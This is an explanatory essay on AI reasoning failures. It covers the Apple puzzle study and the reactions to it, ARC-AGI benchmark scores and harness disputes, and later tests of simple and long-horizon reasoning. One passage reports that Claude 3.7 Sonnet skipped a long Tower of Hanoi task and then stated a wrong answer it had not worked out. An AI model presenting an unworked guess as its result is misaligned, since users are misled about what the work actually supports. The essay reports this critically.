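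Little besides the timing supports this suspicion. Four of the six researchers had published a similar critique of language models in October 2024, months away from any developer conference. Possible bias is also a reason to check a study rather than ignore it. People who checked this one found real errors, but the errors did not overturn its central observation.

### A joke that passed for a refutation

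The most popular reply to the study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke. Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funding organization Open Philanthropy, posted it on June 10, 2025. Its first version listed the AI model Claude Opus as lead author, under the name "C. Opus" of Anthropic.

Three days later, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called the comment "a detailed rebuttal", though it did mention that Claude was a co-author. The article also changed a quotation. In the comment, a model stops listing moves "to avoid making this too long", but in the article it stops "to save tokens", which fits the argument about token limits much better.

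RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* went further and treated the comment as an official response from Anthropic. After the joke became known, the site added a correction saying that this "changes the narrative, even if the arguments it makes are the same". Fudzilla called Lawsen "a top boffin".

Lawsen then wrote about what had happened. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes him describing his "first real taste" of going viral and calling the experience "kind of scary". *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a longer passage, in which Lawsen says he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher in the field told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality. His "obvious satire" was therefore "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit".

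The joke still misled some readers after it was corrected. In November 2025, five months later, a machine-learning reading group in Austin discussed the comment as research from Anthropic. Hongsup Shin, who wrote up the meeting, added a correction after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus compared Lawsen's comment to the Sokal hoax, in which a physicist got deliberate nonsense published in a cultural-studies journal in 1996. He called it "pathetic" that people were still sharing the comment. Lawsen made a bad calculation about token limits but correctly observed that some of the puzzles were unsolvable, so readers were wrong to accept or dismiss the whole comment.

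### An earlier Apple study had a similar reception

*GSM-Symbolic*, an October 2024 critique by Mirzadeh and five colleagues at Apple, tested models on variations of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. The researchers turned its questions into templates to produce many versions of the same problem with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied from version to version and fell when the numbers changed, although a model that understood the method should do equally well on all of them.

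In a variant called GSM-NoOp, the researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores on such problems fell by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 points.

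Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that this happens because current models imitate steps from their training data and don't perform genuine logical reasoning. In *AI's mathematical mirage*, an article for IBM, Brodsky reported that the study had "cast doubt" on whether the models could reason. Marcus stated the hypothesis as fact in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*. He highlighted a summary's claim that changing names alone can alter results by about 10%, and concluded that nobody could build reliable agents "on this foundation".

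The scores support a more modest claim than that no model can reason at all. A model that loses marks because of an irrelevant detail about small kiwis is unreliable in a way that matters, and its original score probably exaggerated its ability. But the size of the loss varied greatly between models. If reasoning is something a model either has or lacks, it is unclear why o1-preview lost so much less than the weakest models.

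Chan, who thought little of the puzzle study, counts the GSM-NoOp result among the better criticisms of LLMs. Chan also found a similar effect in one of Apple's puzzles. Models did much better on the three-pair River Crossing puzzle when the prompt used its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes they gave a correct answer after their written reasoning had failed to reach one, which suggests that they remembered the solution. These findings are good evidence for Apple's suspicion about memorization.

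### Did the two sides disagree about the data?

People mostly did not draw conclusions about AGI from the Apple study. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Chan acknowledges that no LLM of the time could write out all 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in the format Apple required, and Marcus acknowledges that models could sometimes solve the puzzles by writing code. Both accept that people also make mistakes on long versions of the puzzles.

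They disagreed about why the models failed. When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working it out. Chan sees the shorter reasoning as "evidence of good judgment". It may well have been good judgment to avoid a thousand tedious moves, but not to make up an answer afterwards.

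The larger disagreement was about what kind of system the failure counted against. Marcus doubts that LLMs "on their own" could ever achieve AGI. Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model by itself when ordinary chatbots already come with a code interpreter and internet access. But the two nearly agree about models that run their own code. Marcus calls such systems a vindication of his views and objects only that they don't yet work reliably and in general.

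That remaining claim can at least be tested. The two newer models that Koplow and colleagues tested rarely failed once they could run code. This result favors Chan, although it comes from only one kind of puzzle.

Marcus and Chan also have different standards for AGI. Chan concedes that LLMs fall short if AGI must write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, but adds that human intelligence doesn't require this. Chan is interested in the ability to recognize when a program would do the job better and to write one. Marcus would therefore count a model that fails by hand but succeeds with code as evidence against AGI if the model has to work alone, while Chan would count it as evidence of general ability.

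Chan sets three conditions for a convincing case that LLMs face a fundamental limit. It should rest on a mathematical proof or a strong trend across many tasks, since results on toy problems have often failed to generalize. It should address the abilities that make people optimistic about LLMs, such as writing software. And it should explain why researchers won't overcome the limit, given that GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers in 2020 and that models five years later could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour.

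The Apple study meets none of these conditions. The last is very hard to meet, though, because critics would have to predict what researchers will fail to invent. Optimists who expect every weakness to disappear are making the same kind of prediction, and they should have to defend it too.

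## How long did the failures on the ARC-AGI tests last?

The three ARC-AGI tests are a good record of how long reasoning failures last, because the ARC Prize Foundation built each one around tasks that people could do and leading AI systems could not. AI systems took about five years to reach 85% on the first test, about one year on the second, and less than six months on the third. Leading models have passed 85% on the third test only with a harness that preserves their reasoning between moves. The foundation did not use such a harness at first.

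### What each test involves

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the foundation, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need only very basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so neither general knowledge nor memorized answers should help.

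ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but the solver may have to apply several rules in order or treat a shape as a symbol for something else. According to the foundation's technical paper on the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people solve a task from the first test in about 30 seconds on average and one from the second in about 300.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no instructions. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. AI models get almost no guidance in their prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. The first level of each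 game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

### The scores

In this table, the plain harness keeps only what a model writes in its replies, and the richer one also keeps its private reasoning.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% |
| | Early 2024 | Best system | about 34% |
| | Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
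| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power |
| | Early 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best system at launch | below 4% |
| | Late 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| | December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| | Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| | Spring 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 85% |
| | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
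| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (plain harness) |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (plain) or 99.9% (richer) |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% (plain) |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (plain) or 100% (richer) |

The long failure on ARC-AGI-1 was good evidence about basic language models that answer at once. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up these models more than 10,000-fold, but the best scores stayed around 34%, according to the foundation's paper on the second test, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Scores rose when researchers let systems work on each problem during the test. Some competitors briefly retrained a model on each task's examples, and OpenAI's o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning. Language models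 without such methods still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

The test was somewhat easier than the five years suggest, because few people were trying to solve it for much of that time. Prize money rose from $20,000 in the 2020 competition to over $1 million in the 2024 one, and ARC Prize (2024) reports hearing from several large corporate labs that had started their own projects to solve the test.

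The failures on ARC-AGI-2 did not last as long, perhaps partly because it used the same kind of grid. The foundation suspects that AI companies, by accident or on purpose, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent new tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning chain in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. This is the color code of the ARC-AGI tasks, but the prompt never mentioned it.

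This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because the foundation publishes many practice tasks. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from training on them. A result from December 2026 is more telling. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 had in 2019, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a model isn't close to AGI under anybody's definition, so a narrow skill must be enough for a good part of the test.

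*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the winning score for 2025 as 24%. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with the highest score, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The competition systems must run without internet access, so they can't use a company's largest models.

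The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to train for. It published only 25 of the 135 games, made them easier than the rest, and gave the hidden games mostly different mechanics. But the games weren't entirely new to developers in March 2026, because the foundation had run a preview competition in July and August 2025. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the format had been public for over a year.

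A small image-processing network won that preview. It learned which actions were likely to change the screen and scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by exploring until something worked. Seven months later, the best language models scored below 1% on the full test. The games were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the language models were doing something badly wrong.

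### How the foundation scores a game

The score for each level of ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. The foundation divides the human number by the AI's number and squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. Without squaring, it would score 10%.

| Human actions | AI actions | Ratio | Score for the level |
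|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The foundation squares the ratio because otherwise a system that blundered through twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first carries one-fifteenth of the weight and the last carries five-fifteenths. An AI that finished the first three levels at human speed and then got stuck would score 40% for the game. If it took twice as many actions as people did on those levels, it would score 10%.

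In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the first of seven levels in 37 actions and then got stuck, scoring 2.04%. The first level carries 1/28 of the weight in a seven-level game, so the model must have earned about 57% for that level, which implies that the human figure was about 28 actions.

The models scored so low at launch because they failed to finish most levels, not because the scoring was harsh. To save money, the foundation stops an official run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the 100-action attempt in its own example could not occur on the official leaderboard. Any level a model finishes earns at least 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% overall, so the levels it finished carried at most one-eighth of the total weight.

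### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. The AI figure uses the scoring rule above. The human figure means that for every game, at least two people out of a panel of about ten finished it.

A typical person does not finish every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which were the easier ones. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

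OpenAI used the foundation's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% under the rule used for AI. This estimate is plausible because people also get credit for the levels they complete before giving up.

The choice of human baseline hardly mattered at launch, since 0.26% is far below both the average tester's 48% and a perfect 100%. It matters much more for scores in the middle. A model that scores 38% is 62 points behind a baseline of 100% but only ten points behind the average tester.

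ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online essay, points out that the leaderboard's 100% for people meant that at least two people had solved each task. On average, nine or ten people attempted each task in the set used for the leaderboard and about 4.8 solved it, so the typical success rate was around 53%. GPT-5.2 was therefore about level with the average tester in December 2025, though the leaderboard made it look 47 points behind. The 98% listed for people on ARC-AGI-1 was calculated differently, as one person's score on all 100 tasks.

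The essay also considered whether many ARC-AGI-2 tasks might have several equally good answers. If so, even a perfect solver would sometimes be marked wrong, and 50% might be close to the highest possible score. Gemini's score of 85% largely ruled that out. The essay's author had not expected such a high score to be possible.

In April 2026, the foundation changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best person on each level to the median person among those who finished that level. On at least one level, an early choice could make the shortest route impossible, so the second-best score depended partly on luck. If the second-best person needs 8 actions and the median person needs 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 16% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

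The foundation also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beat the baseline on most levels could make up for one poor level. Together, the two changes added only about half a percentage point to human and AI scores, so they don't explain the much larger gains that followed. The new baseline is still fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level.

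### The harness dispute

In May 2026, the foundation studied 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they did so badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. Often a model identified what a control did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint, but it never used the two together to copy the pattern. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

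Models also confused the games with familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as though it were Breakout. Sometimes models won a level with a wrong theory of how it worked. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of ka59 on the theory that a click teleported its character, then applied the same theory to the second level and did not recover.

Some of these apparent failures of understanding were probably real, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gave a more mundane explanation for many of them.

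OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply. The official harness kept the reply and discarded the reasoning after every action. On its next turn, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. It therefore had to work out the game again.

The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about the last 42 boards. In one of the public games, a late level takes people about 50 actions.

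OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to redo its reasoning on each turn.

This casts doubt on part of the foundation's earlier diagnosis. It had criticized GPT-5.5 for drifting between theories, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, without settling on one. Losing its reasoning after every move might have caused that drift. However, the models could have kept notes in their replies, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester when it had its full memory.

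OpenAI's result also didn't show that its model had overtaken Anthropic's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's record of 30.2%, but the 38.3% came from the easier public games, which the foundation never uses for its official scores. On the hidden games, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness. If the new settings had improved that score by the same proportion, it would have reached about 22%.

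The foundation had good reasons for wanting one plain harness. It wanted to compare companies fairly and to measure the models' intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever wrote the software around them. It had also seen that a specially designed harness can be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its past moves with code, developing it on three of the public games. The foundation then tried it on games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

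That is a strong argument against trusting harnesses designed for particular games, but a weaker one against OpenAI's two settings, which OpenAI developed for general use. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply that The Decoder reported. Harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge about it, were not allowed, but general settings available to all customers were. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

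The foundation had partly expected this, predicting in its technical paper that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had. Since September 2026, the foundation has reported results from both kinds of harness.

The richer harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people. The people in ARC Prize's testing center could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, but OpenAI's models could not. ARC Prize nonetheless wrote, when it published its human results in April, that people and AI had received identical information and that "Neither had an informational advantage." The plain harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, which is also a reasonable thing to test.

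GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort show how much this matters.

| Reasoning effort | Plain harness | Richer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort makes a big difference with the plain harness but almost none with the richer one. Strangely, with the plain harness, the model does better with no private reasoning than with a little. The foundation doesn't explain why. One guess is that without private reasoning, the model does more of its thinking in its replies, which the plain harness keeps.

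The harness can't account for the whole improvement, because OpenAI's official score with the plain harness rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra within a few months. The models had become much better at the games, and scores from the old harness had understated what they could do.

### A prediction that failed

Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more actions than people, and that efficiency in actions would remain "a dividing line between humans and AI." The foundation has since said it was wrong. It found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and with the richer harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

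The foundation still thinks the prediction holds for systems that try one thing after another. But leading models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. That pattern may also help explain why scores rose so suddenly, since a model's score for a level can jump from zero to nearly full marks once it works out what the level is about.

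The replays give some idea of how GPT-6 Astra did this. It kept shorthand notes on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and wrote four programs: one to find its way through the maze, one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols and one to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation counts that test separately because its human testers had no such tools.

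The run that scored 99.9% used few actions but cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Cost is relevant because the foundation's definition of AGI includes efficiency, although it measures efficiency mainly in actions. The cost gap may not last either. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, while the human testers got $5 for each task they solved, plus a fee for showing up.

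### What saturation shows, according to the foundation

When the foundation released its human results in April 2026, it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Less than five months later, GPT-6 Astra had met the foundation's own standard for beating the test by matching or exceeding human efficiency on games it had not seen before. The foundation called this a "step-function change" in what leading models could do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was still not AGI.

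The foundation had given the same warning at launch, so that refusal wasn't an excuse made up afterwards. Outside these games, the rules can change, and often nobody has decided what counts as winning.

The result fits less well with another claim from the foundation's technical paper, that reasoning models do well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and developers can train them with exact feedback on their answers. The foundation called their limited ability to handle unfamiliar domains a key reason they fall short of AGI. It designed the hidden games to be unfamiliar, but within months a reasoning model had solved nearly all of them.

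A defender of the claim could argue that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on many similar games. The technical paper warned about this, and outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the training data. Some evidence suggests that the ability is broader, however. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so the model already had some relevant knowledge.

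The competition results show that by the end of 2026, playing these games well no longer required a leading company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open-source language model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using one graphics card for nine hours. The system tested guesses about each game in short bursts and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices working together. Because the system was built specifically for ARC-AGI tasks, the foundation would not treat its score as a measure of general intelligence.

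Still, Faisal reports that the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56% and that the competition's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. It sees this as a separate ability from working out the rules of a game someone else designed.

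## Which reasoning failures remain in late 2026?

In late 2026, the easiest failures to demonstrate involve questions much simpler than an ARC-AGI game. A leading model may miscount the coffee mugs in a picture or give the textbook answer to an altered riddle. Researchers have also kept finding reasoning cliffs like those Apple reported, but mostly in models that their makers have since replaced.

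### A test made of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. The Google researchers grouped the prompts into 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change names, wording or details of a picture but need the same skill. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front are not steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models could not run code or search the web.

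A prompt qualified only if at least one model from an earlier panel got it wrong and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system, a criterion the researchers call "Shock Value". The scores therefore describe performance on suspected weak spots, not on typical questions. The researchers didn't choose prompts to target the newest models, though, since 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts.

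The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Four people attempted each original prompt without a calculator, typically taking about a minute, and were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models beat that figure, even though the researchers had kept only families whose original prompt at least three of the four people solved.

The main score is much stricter. The researchers collected six answers to each prompt and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be correct. They then multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family. A model gets full marks for a family only if all 24 answers are correct, and a single wrong answer cuts the score to one third.

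| Wrong answers among the family's 24 | Score for the family |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One | 33% |
| Two, on different prompts | 11% |
| Two, on the same prompt | 7% |
| Three, on the same prompt | 0% |

By this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The rule also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on whole families.

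### Are the models unreliable?

Kelly and colleagues describe the drop from about 97% to 85.8% as a lack of reliability. That is true in one sense, but the best models are surprisingly consistent from one try to the next.

When a top model fails, it usually fails on the same prompts repeatedly. The score requires 16 correct answers across four prompts. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on every try, it would score 0.97^16, or about 61%. If it instead always solved 97% of prompts and never solved the other 3%, repeating a prompt would make no difference, and its expected score would be 0.97^4, or 88.5%. The actual average is 85.8%, much closer to the second figure.

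GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model failing the same prompts repeatedly. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and three more tries raised the chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%. It failed all four tries on about 2% of the prompts, or roughly 11 of the 544. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent. It was right 68.7% of the time on one try and at least once in four tries 83.6% of the time, but it got all four right only 52.6% of the time, so the same question often produced both right and wrong answers. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the lost marks came from prompts a model never solved and half from prompts it solved sometimes.

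Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because nearly all of them solved every family at least once. This standard is very lenient, since a model can meet it with one correct answer in 16, even if it fails three of the four prompts every time.

A model that couldn't count would fail all four prompts in a counting family, but among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had just one troublesome prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. Failing one prompt therefore does little to predict whether a model will fail the others in the same family.

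So the models have the general skill, but something about certain prompts makes them fail. Often many models fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The researchers had checked that this variant was clear and used the same logic as the rest. But their human volunteers only attempted original prompts, so we don't know how many people would have failed the variant.

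No one asked people to answer 16 times, either. A person who is right 90.8% of the time and makes slips at random would get all 16 answers in a family right about 21% of the time. If they always missed the same prompts, the figure would be about 68%. Both are well below what the top models achieved. A careful person who checked their work would presumably do better, but the comparison makes it hard to treat 85.8% as a sign that models lack something all people have.

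### Failures of eyesight

According to Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The two most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The model's count was often off by one, and some objects were partly hidden, like keys bunched on a ring.

A model that sees five mugs where there are six can reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer, because it started from wrong information. If most of the remaining failures are like this, calling them reasoning failures is misleading.

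A second result supports that reading. If the trouble were in the reasoning, more reasoning should help. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision families.

Models did best on mathematical and verbal prompts and worst on visual ones, the reverse of the human volunteers. The volunteers were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved.

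However, the 73% figure depends on the judgment of an AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models tested. It assigned the causes after reading one failed response for each prompt and model. A second judge, from Google, reached 72%, so the total is probably about right, but seeing and reasoning are hard to separate. Tracing a path through a tangle of arrows, for example, takes some of both.

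The figure also mostly describes weaker models, because they make most of the mistakes. The two lowest-ranked models produced about a third of all wrong answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra produced only about 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and algorithmic families and about 90% on each of the other three groups, which include vision and verbal reasoning. Vision may therefore no longer be the best model's main weakness, though the evidence is thin because the verbal group has only 18 families.

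Some of the mistakes were plainly failures of reasoning. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the altered detail, or accepted a false premise. Apple's researchers saw similar errors in 2024 when they added irrelevant details about kiwis to school math problems. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. Nearly all of these came from the smallest models.

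### Cliffs in graphs and proofs

Every prompt in *Humanity's First Exam* is short, so failures on long problems have to be tested separately. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a test that avoided the objections to Apple's puzzles, mainly that some answers were too long to write.

The researchers gave models a shuffled list of one-way connections between numbered points and asked for a route from one point to another. Suppose 5 leads to 3 and 4, 3 leads to 6, and 4 leads only to 1. Someone going from 5 to 6 has to look two steps ahead to know that 3 is the right first move. They call this distance the lookahead, and they raised it from 2 to 800.

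The test covered DeepSeek's R1 and V3, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, and, on a small part of the problems, the full o3. On an older benchmark of the same kind, o3-mini had scored 99% and R1 96%, but even the hard problems in that benchmark have an average lookahead below two. On the new problems, every model's accuracy fell abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, mostly to zero. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 found 10% of the routes when there were two possible first moves and none when there were more.

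Token limits did not cause this, because the reasoning models rarely reached them. The models wrote less as the problems got harder, which Apple's researchers had also found.

Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's reasoning traces in which it had wrongly decided that there was no route. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a connection that was in the list, and then reasoned correctly from there. Even when the points formed a single chain with no choices to make, accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, but every model was nearly perfect when the chain's connections were listed in the right order. These failures look at least as much like trouble finding the right line in a long, jumbled list as like limited reasoning, though the researchers take them as proof of the latter.

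The researchers also turned the same problems into sentences with invented words ("If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf") and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy collapsed much sooner, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It settled near 50% with two possible steps and near 25% with four, which is what guessing would give.

The paper also estimates how often such hard cases occur. In large collections of real data, including one drawn from the knowledge base Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all connections are within the range these models could handle. Hard cases are more common among proofs. Half of the proofs in the NaturalProofs collection run to 16 lines or more, and a quarter run to 32 or more, which is where the models' accuracy on proof steps collapsed.

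Both estimates are rough. The first treats every pair of points in a database as a question someone might ask, although people mostly ask about closely connected things. The second uses the number of lines in a proof as a stand-in for lookahead. Still, finding that models handle most cases but not the long ones is more helpful to a user than a bare claim that models can't reason.

None of these models is current. By late 2026, OpenAI was several generations past o3, so the study can't show whether or where today's models would fail.

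### Puzzles with explicit rules

The April 2026 study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, used newer models and a much wider range of puzzles than the three it shared with Apple. The additions included Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the water-jug problem, in which the player measures out an exact amount of water using two jugs of different sizes. A program checked every step against the rules. The six models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus. Their makers have all released newer models since.

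Across the nine puzzles, accuracy often fell by more than half once difficulty passed a certain point, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers also report that a model's gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. That finding is more relevant to AGI than the drops in accuracy, because a general ability should transfer.

The study defines its "collapse threshold" as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has a steepest point, so even a model that got worse very gradually would have a threshold. Telling whether accuracy collapsed also requires looking at the size and speed of the drop.

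The study's worked example of the water-jug problem also shows how easily long procedures go wrong. The goal is to measure four liters with jugs that hold three and five. The listed steps stop one pour short of the solution, with two liters in one jug and five in the other. The text describes the problem as solved, although a model that gave this answer would have failed under the study's scoring rule.

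The more recent tests by Koplow and colleagues suggest that cliffs had not disappeared by mid-2026, but mainly affected models that couldn't run code.

### The Stroop test

In the Stroop test, a psychological test from the 1930s, people see color names printed in ink of other colors and have to name the ink color. They read the words automatically, which interferes with naming the ink color. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as images containing up to 40 words, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

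When words named a different color from the one they were printed in, GPT-4o identified 91% of the print colors correctly in a list of five, 57% in a list of ten and 15% in a list of 40, according to PNAS Nexus's press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-4o did, but fell to 24% at 40 words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that people stay around 95% accurate even in hour-long tests.

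When the researchers replaced the words with strings of the letter X, the models named the colors almost perfectly, so an inability to identify colors doesn't explain their errors. With real words, they drifted from naming the ink colors to reading the words.

Both models were outdated by the time the study appeared, and many readers complained. The researchers had run a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvement. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* opened its summary with these three models, although the detailed results came from the older two.

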